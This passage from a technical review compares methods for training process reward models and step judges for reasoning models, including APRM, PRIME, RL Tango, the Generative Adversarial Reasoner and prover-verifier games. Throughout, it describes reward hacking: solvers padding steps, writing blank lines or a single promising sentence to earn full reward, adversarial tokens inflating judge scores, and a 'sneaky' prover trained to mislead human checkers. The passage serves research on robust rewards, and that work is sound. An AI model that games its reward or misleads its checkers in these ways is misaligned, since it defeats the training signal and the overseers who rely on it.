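A process reward model can also supply the reward for training the solver. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several solutions to the same problem. One version received a reward only for a correct final answer, and the others also received a reward from a process reward model.

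| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 59.8 | 21.0 |
| With ReST-MCTS | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 61.4 | 23.3 |
| With APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 65.7 | 25.3 |

APRM did best on all five tests. On average, it beat the final-answer reward by 7.1 points and ReST-MCTS by 4.4 points, nearly twice its advantage when it only guided the solver's search. This is the paper's most encouraging result, because accuracy should have suffered if APRM had serious weaknesses that the solver could reach in this run.

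The reward could still cause problems in longer training because it sums the probabilities that the process reward model gives to each step, so a solution can earn more by having more steps. Five steps at 0.99 earn 4.95, while ten steps at 0.90 earn 9.0, even though the second solution is more likely to contain an error. A solver could raise its reward by splitting its work into small, safe steps or by adding true but useless ones. The KL penalty and the reward for a correct answer limit this, but accuracy figures don't measure whether the solutions became padded. Multiplying the probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did, would remove the incentive because an extra step could not raise the score.

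### What the training costs

APRM took 72 GPU hours to train, 20 percent more than the 60 for ReST-MCTS and slightly less than the one-quarter increase stated in the paper. The two require the same compute at test time because the solver needs only the finished process reward model, not the generator.

The bigger drawback may be the data APRM needs. It doesn't need people to label individual steps, but it does need a worked solution for every training problem, because the generator needs correct steps to corrupt and the checker needs something to compare the corrupted steps with. ReST-MCTS needs only the final answers. Worked solutions are easy to find for school and competition mathematics, but much scarcer for research problems or long programming tasks. Without them, a developer would need another way to confirm errors, such as the repeated solver attempts in *SPC*.

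## Training a solver and its step-by-step judge together

Several other methods train the process reward model, or judge, on a solver's own mistakes instead of using APRM's error generator. The solver learns from the judge's scores, and the judge keeps learning from the solver's latest attempts. Most of these methods need only a final answer for each problem, not a worked solution.

### What happens when the judge stays fixed

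Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Choudhury first recorded 10,000 games and rated each action by the outcomes of the games that included it. A process reward model learned to predict these ratings, and the Llama model then trained on its predictions. The process reward rose throughout training, but the success rate began to fall after 400 steps, from 82 to 70 percent.

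Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping an ensemble would reveal the problem. All the models' scores rose during training, even though the policy was getting worse. The spread between their scores could still have grown.

Retraining the judge on games played by the latest policy helped. Over three rounds, the success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and then 88.1 percent, although the last gain was about three tasks. In each round, a KL penalty kept the new policy close to the previous one, because the judge had been trained only on that policy's games.

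In mathematics, a fixed judge can fail much faster. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used it as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter solver. By about the 30th of 532 planned iterations, the solver was writing little more than a blank line, and the judge was giving these answers a reward of about 0.65.

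The solver took until about iteration 100 to exploit a second judge, which was trained without any labels. It learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for the constant c in the equation of a parabola through two points, it wrote only that it would start by using the two points, and received a reward of 0.98.

The way step scores are combined helps explain this. Adding them up rewards padding, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a remedy called PURE that uses the lowest step score instead. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE, but under this rule a further step can lower the reward and never raise it. A complete solution whose weakest step scores 0.90 earns less than a single safe step that scores 0.98. Multiplying the scores has the same flaw. A judge that scores only correctness can give a true sentence a high score even if it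 leaves the problem unsolved.

Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the data did not reliably prevent the collapse, and one smaller solver collapsed earlier with this addition. But fixed judges don't always fail. Two solvers already specialised in mathematics finished training on the label-free judge with no sign of reward hacking. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged about 4 points higher than when it was trained on final answers.

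### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an earlier OpenAI project, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) updated the judge in rounds and gave it an opponent. They wanted language models to write solutions that people could check easily. They trained a large model, the prover, in two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover tries to write correct solutions that convince a smaller judge, and a "sneaky" prover tries to convince it with incorrect ones.

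In each round, the judge first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The researchers then train the prover against the new judge. The prover's reward must be higher for any solution that suits its role than for any that doesn't, and among suitable solutions, it must be higher for the more convincing ones. For example, if v is the judge's score between 0 and 1, the reward could be 1 + v for suitable solutions and 0 for all others. A sneaky prover would then receive 1.8 for a wrong solution that the judge scores at 0.8, and 0 for a correct one.

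The answer key determines which solutions are correct, so the judge can't raise its reward by agreeing with the prover. Over the rounds, the judge became harder to fool, including by attacks it had not trained on. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training produces both a robust judge and a model that is good at misleading people.

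The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They also prove that an idealized version of the game has an equilibrium in which the prover always solves the problem convincingly and the judge rejects every wrong answer. The proof assumes that the prover can represent any function, and they do not guarantee that training real networks will find this equilibrium.

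### PRIME: token rewards from final answers

The judge in a prover-verifier game scores whole solutions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, found a way to score every token while still using only final answers as labels. Their method, PRIME, uses a second language model as the judge and compares its probabilities with those of a fixed reference model:

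reward for token t = β log( π_judge(token t | earlier text) / π_ref(token t | earlier text) )

The researchers set β to 0.05. If the judge gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035. If the judge gives it 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.4, the reward is −0.069.

The token rewards add up to a score r for the whole solution, and the judge's predicted probability of a correct final answer is 1 / (1 + e^−r). A score of 1.2 means a probability of 0.77. If the answer is wrong, the loss is −log 0.23, or about 1.46, and the update makes the judge less likely to write that solution. Tokens that appear mostly in correct solutions gradually become more probable under the judge than under the reference model. When a token is equally common in correct and incorrect solutions, the updates push its reward in both directions, so it stays near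 zero.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classes judges of this type as implicit process reward models, because they learn step rewards without step labels. The formula comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which reports, surprisingly, that adding step-level data brought no further improvement. PRIME's contribution is to update the judge during reinforcement learning:

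1. The solver writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs tests on code, and drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the solver.
3. The judge computes its token rewards.
4. The judge trains on the same solutions and their final results.
5. The solver trains on the token rewards plus the final result.

After 240 steps, the solver averaged 41.0 percent on seven mathematics and coding tests. A solver trained with the same algorithm, RLOO, but only on final results averaged 36.9 percent. The first solver needed 40 percent as many steps to reach the second's training reward. The gain in average test score was 4.1 points with RLOO, 3.6 with PPO, 1.8 with REINFORCE and 1.7 with GRPO.

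Cui and colleagues also tested whether updating the judge matters. They trained a judge in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and compared a frozen copy with one that kept learning. The frozen judge started with high accuracy but got steadily worse as the solver changed, while the updated judge improved. The best solver came from a simpler setup, in which the judge began as a copy of the starting solver and so gave every token a reward of zero at first. The researchers suspect that this judge did well because it had learned only from the solver's own solutions.

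This accuracy measures how often the judge scores a solution with a correct answer above one with a wrong answer. It is weak evidence about how well the judge scores individual tokens. Every update fits the judge to the answer key, but only through the total score, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens would fit the key equally well.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the log-ratio to agents that act over many turns, training its judge on pairs of attempts using the Bradley-Terry model. The paper describes PRIME as usable only with binary outcomes, although Cui and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed as the outcome for code. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists another system, Cooper, that also updates the policy and the reward model together.

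### RL Tango: a judge that writes its verdicts

PRIME's judge gives a number for each token without any reasoning. Researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab argue that such a judge is easier to exploit. In *RL Tango* (2025), they replace it with a language model that reads a whole solution, writes a comment and a verdict on each step, and ends with an overall verdict. Because the model samples its text, its verdicts on the same solution may vary between attempts, which the researchers expect to make exploits less reliable.

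The judge is also trained with reinforcement learning. It earns 1 point if its final verdict matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nobody labels the steps. The solver earns 1 point for a correct final answer, and each of its K steps earns 1/K if the judge calls it correct and −1/K if not. The judge is updated once for every three solver updates.

Early in training, the judge quickly collapsed into calling every solution incorrect, which worked well because most of the solver's answers were still wrong. If 32 of 256 solutions are correct, a judge that does this is right 87.5 percent of the time. The researchers fixed the problem by weighting each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or incorrect. In this example, each correct solution would count √7, or about 2.6, times as much as an incorrect one. They also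 trained the judge alone for 40 steps before the solver began to use its verdicts.

Dividing by K should keep the solver from gaining by adding steps, but a later adjustment makes the reward depend on length again. The method pools the step rewards from all solutions to a problem, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and adds up the results for each solution. Suppose two solutions have four and eight steps, and the judge approves every step. Both raw totals are 1, but after the adjustment the shorter solution gets about +5.7 and the longer one about −5.7. The formula therefore favours shorter solutions when the judge approves most steps, and Gadetsky and colleagues saw solvers collapse in the same direction. Tango is better protected against this because a solver that stops early loses the reward for a correct answer. The judge's share of the solver's training signal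 also starts at 10 percent with GRPO and decays to 0.1 percent.

The table compares two solvers with 7 billion parameters after 200 steps of GRPO.

| Test | Final answer only | With Tango |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Average | 37.0 | 46.1 |

The score on AIME 2025 doubled from three correct answers out of 30 to six. The AMC and AIME tests together contain 100 problems, and 11 more correct answers on them account for 70 percent of the average gain. The improvements on the two larger tests are more dependable. The averages also rose by similar amounts with two other training algorithms. The Tango solver, trained for 300 steps on the same data and base model as PRIME, averaged 49.5 percent, compared with 44.8 percent for PRIME.

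The judge also learned something about individual steps. On ProcessBench, its F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, was 43.9, compared with 35.1 for the judge that Cui and colleagues had trained in advance. Tango's judge did best on the hardest problems, but Skywork-PRM-7B, a model of the same size, was clearly better on school mathematics.

The researchers tested the effect of updating both models in a small experiment where the task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so a program could check every step. The solver did best when both models learned, and the judge became better at judging steps even though its reward depended only on the final verdict. When the researchers froze the solver, the judge soon stopped improving. When they froze the judge, the solver ended up worse than one trained without a judge, because the early step verdicts were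 misleading.

### The Generative Adversarial Reasoner

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) add examples of good reasoning as another source of evidence for the judge. Their method, GAR, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real examples.

Modern solvers may write thousands of tokens before answering, and the researchers found that a judge is often unreliable when assessing text that long, so they cut the reasoning into slices. A program splits the text at delimiters, then joins neighbouring pieces until a new line of thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. For each slice, the judge writes a brief analysis, answers yes or no to whether the reasoning is sound, and starts to explain its verdict. It must stop after 128 tokens.

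The solver's reward is

solver's reward = A + (number of sound slices / number of slices)

where A is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with six of ten slices judged sound earns 1.6, and a wrong answer with nine of ten earns 0.9. A wrong answer can therefore never earn more than a correct one, however much the judge likes its reasoning.

The judge's reward has two parts:

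judge's reward = D + 0.5 × alignment

D = average of log p over reference slices + average of log(1 − p) over the solver's slices

Here p is the judge's estimate of the probability that a slice comes from the reference reasoning. If p is 0.9 for every reference slice and 0.1 for every solver slice, D is −0.21. If the judge can't tell them apart and gives 0.5 to all, D is −1.39. The alignment term measures how often the slice verdicts match the final result, where "sound" matches a correct answer and "unsound" matches a wrong one.

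Before joint training, the researchers fine-tune the judge on slices labelled by OpenAI's o4-mini, with equal numbers of sound and unsound examples. The two models then train together for 400 steps. For each batch, the solver writes solutions, and a program slices them and mixes them with an equal number of reference slices. The judge scores the slices, and both models update. Only the solver is needed at test time.

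Neither part of the judge's reward measures soundness directly. Suppose a solution has a wrong answer and ten slices, of which only the last three are unsound. A judge that marks every slice accurately gets an alignment of only 0.3, because only its three "unsound" verdicts match the wrong answer. A judge that rejects all ten gets 1.0. D has a similar problem, since it rewards the judge for giving low scores to the solver's slices even if they are correct. If the solver learned to write exactly like the reference, the judge could do no better than give everything 0.5, so D would no longer help it find errors.

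Some of what the solver learns from D may be style. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained the judge to tell reasoning by Google's Gemini from reasoning by DeepSeek, then used it to train a solver. Human experts distinguished the solver's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3 percent of the time without this training and 55.9 percent of the time with it, which is close to guessing. The researchers present this as a useful way to transfer a style of reasoning, but it also means that a solver can get a high score from the judge by matching the reference's style.

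In one of the paper's examples, the judge reaches the right verdict on bad grounds. While working out which numbers are the difference of two positive squares, the solver concluded that all odd numbers and all multiples of 4 are. The judge rejected the slice, correctly noting that 4 doesn't work, but it accepted the claim about odd numbers even though 1 doesn't work either. It also suggested that the solver's rule fails when a quarter of the number is the square of a prime. That is false, because a quarter of 16 is 2² and 16 = 5² − 3². Training doesn't correct such explanations because the judge's reward depends on the verdict.

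The table shows how much each part contributed for a 7-billion-parameter solver with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting solver | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With a fixed, ordinary judge | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a fixed judge fine-tuned on slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Judge updated on alignment only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Judge updated on D only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
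| Full GAR | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The paper's 7.3-point gain on AIME 2024 is measured from the starting solver. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 2.3 points, using a fixed fine-tuned judge added another 2.3, and updating the judge added the remaining 2.7. On a 30-problem test, 2.7 points is less than one extra problem, but the figures are averages over 30 runs, and AIME 2025 shows the same pattern. The larger gain for a Llama solver, from 43.7 to 53.7, also includes whatever the final-answer reward would have added alone. Joint training took 19 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the 128-token limit, it took 43 hours and did no better.

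Liu and colleagues also tried training without final answers. The solver stopped after three slices, and its only reward was the judge's scores. The solver reached 57.7 percent on AIME 2024 after 6 hours, slightly above the 56.3 percent from ordinary training. They suggest using this method for proofs, which have no final answer to check. But a partial solution has no final answer for the alignment term to compare with, so only the judge's initial fine-tuning and the reference reasoning still constrain the judge.

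Choudhury had some success with a similar anchor in ALFWorld. A judge learned to distinguish 10,000 games played by an expert policy from games played by all earlier versions of the solver, without being told which games succeeded. The solver's success rate rose from 64.9 percent to 82.8 percent after one round and 86.6 percent after two, compared with 91.0 percent for the expert. Imitation works well when the expert is better than the solver, but it gives no clear direction for improvement once the solver catches up.

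### How the two models can drift together

When the solver and judge train together, each can adapt to the other until the judge approves the solver's work whether or not it is correct. The answer key usually prevents this, but its influence can shrink as the solver improves. Under GRPO, if the solver's attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, the final-answer reward is the same for each and cancels out. With five attempts per problem, this happens 9 percent of the time if the solver gets 60 percent of attempts right, and 59 percent of the time if it gets 90 percent right.

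When every solution in a group is correct, the judge's scores alone determine GAR's update. Suppose four correct solutions have 80, 85, 90 and 95 percent of their slices judged sound. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns these small differences into advantages of −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. In a group with two correct answers, two wrong ones and equal slice scores, the advantages would be 1 and −1. Small differences in the judge's scores can therefore move the solver as much as the difference between right and wrong answers. PRIME largely avoids this by dropping problems that are too easy or too hard. Tango does so by calculating separate advantages for correctness and for the judge's scores, and by reducing the judge's weight over time.

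Training against the answer key also can't correct bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that reinforcement learning on final answers encourages solvers to guess an answer and then check it, because this gets more reward than giving up and the same reward as a real derivation. All the judges trained on final answers are likewise rewarded for approving such solutions. If the share of these solutions grew during joint training, both models' rewards could keep rising.

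The judges in PRIME, Tango and GAR train only on the solver's current work, so they may get worse at detecting mistakes that the solver has stopped making. Kirchner and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping solutions from earlier provers, much as APRM keeps older errors. Their sneaky prover also searched for errors that an honest solver would seldom make.

Without an answer key, training can reward agreement alone, regardless of accuracy. Gadetsky and colleagues trained their label-free judge to match the verdicts that a language model scored as most plausible for about 13 solutions at a time. Giving every solution the same verdict inflated this score, wherever the real errors were, because each verdict made an identical one more likely to follow. They had to add a correction for this. The risk may be greater when one network plays several roles, as in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning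 with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), since an update to one role can change the others.

Developers can watch for drift by testing the judge on solutions that neither model trains on and in which people have marked the errors. The Tango researchers tested their finished judge this way on ProcessBench. Repeating the test during training would show whether the judge is still getting better at finding errors or only approving more of what the solver writes. The test set also needs recent solutions from the solver, because a judge can stay accurate on old mistakes while missing new ones.

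## How the two approaches compare and when to use each

APRM's developers seem to have run the only direct comparison of Adv-RM and APRM so far. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja et al.) adapts Adv-RM to score reasoning steps, calls the result ARM, and uses it to guide two solvers on the five mathematics tests from its main experiment.

### The direct test

The table gives the simple mean of the five scores, in percent.

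| What guides the solver | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common of five answers) | 75.3 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary step judge trained on human labels | 75.8 | 60.0 |
| ARM | 76.1 | 59.9 |
| "Hard negatives" | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| ReST-MCTS | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| APRM | 83.3 | 81.8 |

APRM beat ARM by 7.2 points with one solver and 21.9 with the other. But ARM did no better than an ordinary step judge built with Lightman and colleagues' method, so its adversarial training seems to have added almost nothing. (The ordinary judge's scores with Gemma are all multiples of five, so they may be rounded.) Either Adv-RM doesn't carry over to reasoning steps or this version of it didn't work. The paper doesn't report how often ARM's search found real errors, which would help determine which explanation is right.

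The description of ARM gives some reasons to doubt this version. Juneja and colleagues trained two process reward models on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and changed only the random seed between them. Bukharin and colleagues also used such a pair in their controlled experiment, but their models had the advantage of being trained on the gold model's own labels.

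ARM then kept the samples with unusually high variance between the two scores. The write-up doesn't mention giving the second model's score more weight, although Adv-RM's search rarely succeeded without this. If ARM used equal weights, many of the steps it labelled as wrong may have been fine. The write-up also doesn't give the number of rounds.

The two methods also used different evidence. APRM had a worked solution for every training problem and a program to check new steps against it, while ARM had human labels for its original data but no check on the steps its generator wrote. A fairer test would give both methods the same worked solutions and use the checker to discard steps that ARM wrongly counts as adversarial examples.

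The "hard negatives" baseline might show how much of APRM's lead comes from the alternating game. The paper doesn't describe this baseline, but its name suggests a judge trained on a fixed set of difficult errors. If so, training on a fixed set accounts for 3.9 points of the 7.2-point gap between ARM and APRM with GPT-OSS-120B, and 16.3 of the 21.9-point gap with Gemma.

None of this applies to advice, summaries or other open-ended responses, which Bukharin and colleagues designed Adv-RM for. The ARM result is therefore weak evidence against using Adv-RM for mathematics and no evidence against using it for chat.

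### How often each adversary updates

In Adv-RM, the adversarial policy learns throughout each search while only the reward model stays fixed, and Bukharin and colleagues run a new search against every retrained reward model. Juneja and colleagues' description of Adv-RM as using a static generator is therefore misleading.

The two approaches differ mainly in how often they alternate between training the adversary and training the reward model. Adv-RM alternated for two rounds. APRM switches every five updates, or about a thousand times if its 5,000 training steps include updates to both models. A long search between switches lets the adversary exploit one weakness to an extreme, while frequent switching exposes new weaknesses in the reward model sooner.

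| | Adv-RM | APRM |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward model scores | A whole response | One reasoning step, given the problem and the earlier steps |
| What marks a response or step as wrong | A low score from a second reward model | A program that compares the step with a worked solution |
| How the adversary updates | A full search against a fixed reward model, repeated after retraining | Five updates at a time, alternating with the reward model |
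| Needed beforehand | Preference pairs and a second reward model | Worked solutions and rules for checking steps |
| Cost and baseline | 672 A100 hours, against 224 for ordinary training, both including the final policy | 72 GPU hours, against 60 for ReST-MCTS, both for the reward model only |
| Typical failure | Misses errors that both reward models share, such as overrating flattery | Accepts theorems whose conditions don't hold, and may learn to reject valid steps that differ from the worked solution |
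| Where tested | General chat prompts, with a gold model, human annotators and judge models | Competition mathematics and university science problems |

The ratios of each method's compute to its baseline's, 3 for Adv-RM and 1.2 for APRM, are not comparable. Adv-RM's ratio rises to 15 if the final policy is excluded. APRM's ratio looks small because its baseline, ReST-MCTS, already includes a tree search.

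### Why the source of the verdict matters more

The timing of updates affects how quickly a reward model learns from its mistakes, but what counts as a mistake depends on how responses are judged. If Adv-RM switched between its two models every five updates, as APRM does, it would still miss any flattery that both reward models overrate. If APRM ran in two long rounds, its errors would be less well matched to the current reward model, but the checker would still label them against a correct solution.

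*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) supports this. Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions to grade-school problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one and added text that might raise the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used step judge. They counted an edit as an exploit only if the new answer was wrong according to an answer key and the judge's score still rose.

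They then fine-tuned the judge on exploits from different sources, using the same number of pairs and training steps for each. Before fine-tuning, a search found exploits for 8 of 54 held-out problems. Afterwards, it found exploits for 2 to 4 of them when the training exploits came from a search for varied attacks, and for 2 when they came from random edits, an exhaustive search or only the strongest attacks. More training on clean solutions alone changed nothing. With an answer key guaranteeing correct labels, how the exploits were found made little difference. But all the exploits relied on padding, so a judge with more varied weaknesses might benefit more from a better search.

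Adding judges is a poor substitute for outside evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a solver's reward was the average confidence of four language models in its solution. Three were frozen models from different developers, and the fourth was the solver itself, which kept changing. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. This fits the proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that enlarging an ensemble doesn't remove a bias its members share.

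Some methods for tasks without an answer key train an adversary and a policy together but still rely on an outside source to judge responses. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic picks the criterion that a response is most likely to fail, and an external validator checks only that one. *RLAC* tests this on factual text and code. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses expert answers instead of a validator. The critic is rewarded for correctly telling whether an answer came from the expert or the policy, and the policy is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. This comparison is weaker evidence of correctness than a validator's check, since an answer can differ from an expert's and still be right.

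Updating does matter when the policy keeps changing. PRIME and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner both did better with an updated judge than with a frozen one, and two newer studies found the same in open-ended tasks:

- In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter critic trained alongside a writing model outperformed a frozen critic with 120 billion parameters on creative writing and research tasks.
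- In *EvoRS* (2026), even a comprehensive fixed reward system became unreliable during training on writing and role play. The researchers had an AI agent revise the criteria, the scoring methods and the way the scores combine, using the policy's latest responses.

None of these experiments varied the source of the verdict and the timing of updates separately. The case for putting the verdict first is therefore based partly on reasoning, and a direct test could change that conclusion.

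### Choosing for general chat

Suppose a company wants a reward model for an assistant that gives advice and explains things. It has preference pairs but no exact way to check answers. It can't use APRM, because a program can't mark advice as wrong just for differing from a reference answer.

The company should first train an ordinary reward model, perhaps with RRM's extra pairs, since they need no search. It should then train a trial policy for longer than it normally would, have people pick out 100 late responses that are worse than the starting policy's, and score these with a candidate second reward model. The results might look like this:

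| Main fault | Responses | Second model scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 45 | 5 |
| Flattery | 30 | 2 |
| Broken or irrelevant text | 25 | 22 |

The second model catches only 29 of the 100, nearly all of them broken text, so the company should work on padding and flattery first, using training pairs that people have checked for those faults. Adv-RM would take another 448 A100 hours, mainly to fix a quarter of the problem. If the second model had caught 80 of the 100, Adv-RM would be the better first step, especially for a company that plans to train several policies with the same reward model.

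If the company runs Adv-RM, people should read the new pairs before adding them to the training data. At two minutes each, reading 1,000 pairs takes about 33 hours. This review would remove most of the wrong labels, but it wouldn't reveal errors the search missed.

If the company has no suitable second reward model, it could use the search by Pathmanathan and Huang instead. When a validator can check the facts or code in responses, the approach in *RLAC* gives more definite judgments than a reward model.

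### Choosing for step-by-step mathematics

APRM is the better choice for a developer who has several thousand competition problems with worked solutions and wants a step judge, first to guide a solver and later to train it. The main reason is that APRM's developers use automatic mathematical checks to determine which steps are wrong. The comparison with ARM is only weak additional support.

APRM's alternating training may not be necessary, though. The developer could begin with a fixed set of corrupted steps that the checker has confirmed as wrong, fine-tune the judge on them and then attack it again. Shihab and Afrin needed only 60 training steps on a small adapter to make their repair. If new attacks still succeed, or the judge gets worse as the solver improves, alternating training is worth the extra work.

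The checker needs testing before either option is used. People could read 100 steps it marked as wrong and count the valid ones. If many are valid, the developer could recheck the steps it marks as wrong with repeated solver attempts, as in *SPC*.

The way the step scores combine also matters. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and the solver appends m steps with an average score of u, the mean score changes by

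m/(k + m) × (u − r)

Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.70. Adding four harmless "checking" steps that average 0.95 raises the mean to 0.825, but the minimum stays at 0.1 because the bad step is still there. In tests on grade-school problems, Shihab and Afrin found 44 exploits when they used the mean and one when they used the minimum. On harder problems the counts were 41 and 19, but the largest gain was 0.232 with the mean and only 0.020 with the minimum.

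The minimum score suits choosing among finished solutions. In training, it can reward a solver for writing almost nothing, as Gadetsky and colleagues found. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the minimum score from the same Qwen judge. Within 100 training steps, the policy had learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which earned the full reward of 1.0 without solving anything. When training the solver, the developer should therefore add a substantial reward for a correct final answer.

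If the problems come with final answers but no worked solutions, PRIME and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner fit better than APRM. The Generative Adversarial Reasoner also needs examples of good reasoning.

### What to measure before trusting the result

The most useful test is a trial reinforcement learning run with an independent measure of quality, because simpler attacks can make a vulnerable judge look robust. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise a judge's score for flawed solutions. On unseen problems, these tokens raised the average score given by a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork judge from 0.305 to 0.924, but lowered the Qwen judge's average from 0.287 to 0.245. The Qwen judge looked robust to this attack, even though it was the judge that gave full marks to the empty promise.

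With the Skywork judge, the policy's reward climbed above 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. Such a large rise in reward without a matching rise in accuracy is a warning sign. The low accuracy alone is not surprising, because the policy was small and the problems were hard.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the increase in reward depended on wording. Training raised the average reward on unseen problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When they rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472, so wording accounted for 43 percent of the gain (0.169 of 0.395 points). A developer could run the same test on chat responses, as long as people confirm that the rephrased versions are equally good.

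After adversarial training, developers should attack the reward model again on new prompts or problems. They should include types of attack that were not in the training data, because Tamber and colleagues found that protection often fails to carry over to them. The severity of the worst remaining exploit matters as well as the number of exploits. After Shihab and Afrin's repair, the largest score increase from a wrong solution fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so a policy could still raise its score with wrong solutions.

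Covering many types of attack doesn't guarantee that the worst remaining one will be mild. Shihab and Afrin prove this and illustrate it with a simulation of 576 attack types. After they repaired 96 percent of the types, the worst remaining one was still 62 percent as severe as the worst at the start.

For a step judge, developers should count false acceptances and false rejections separately. *OC-PRM* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues) shows that false acceptances limit how good best-of-n selection can get, while false rejections mainly increase the number of attempts it needs. Suppose a solver gets a problem right 10 percent of the time. If the judge accepts every correct solution and 10 percent of the wrong ones, only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09), or 53 percent, of the accepted solutions are correct, however many the solver writes. If the judge instead rejects half of the correct solutions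 and all of the wrong ones, every accepted solution is correct, but the solver needs about 20 attempts, instead of 10, to get one.

### Combining them

Disagreement can help decide which examples to send for a more reliable check that needs more compute. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this for models that judge each step of a solution. They put several scoring heads on one network and ran it on solutions to mathematics problems. If the heads disagreed about a step, or their average prediction was less than 95 percent confident, a larger reasoning model labelled the solution. The researchers skipped the other solutions.

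Duan and colleagues' judge, trained with half of the labels, matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions, with an F1 score of 67.3 percent on ProcessBench. It scored 3.3 points higher than a judge trained on the same number of randomly chosen solutions. Gleave and Irving had found no such benefit for reward models trained on summaries. The results may differ partly because Duan and colleagues combined ensemble disagreement with the judge's confidence, which worked better than either signal alone. Their method chose from existing solutions, so it had no adversary.

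In a full combination of the two approaches, a generator would write corrupted steps, an ensemble of judges would score them, and the most informative ones would go to an outside check. Nobody seems to have tested this. The combination would probably add little where a program can easily check every step. It makes more sense for long proofs or research problems, where a verdict takes an expert's time or many solver attempts.

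Some of those checks should go to steps on which the judges agree. All the exploits that Shihab and Afrin found against the Qwen judge also raised a second judge's score, if only slightly, so looking for low scores from the second judge would have missed them. If a developer has 1,000 corrupted steps and experts have time to check 200, the developer might send them the 150 with the most disagreement and 50 chosen at random from those that every judge accepts. If the experts find errors in 10 of those 50, then roughly a fifth of the steps that every judge accepts contain an error that disagreement can't reveal.
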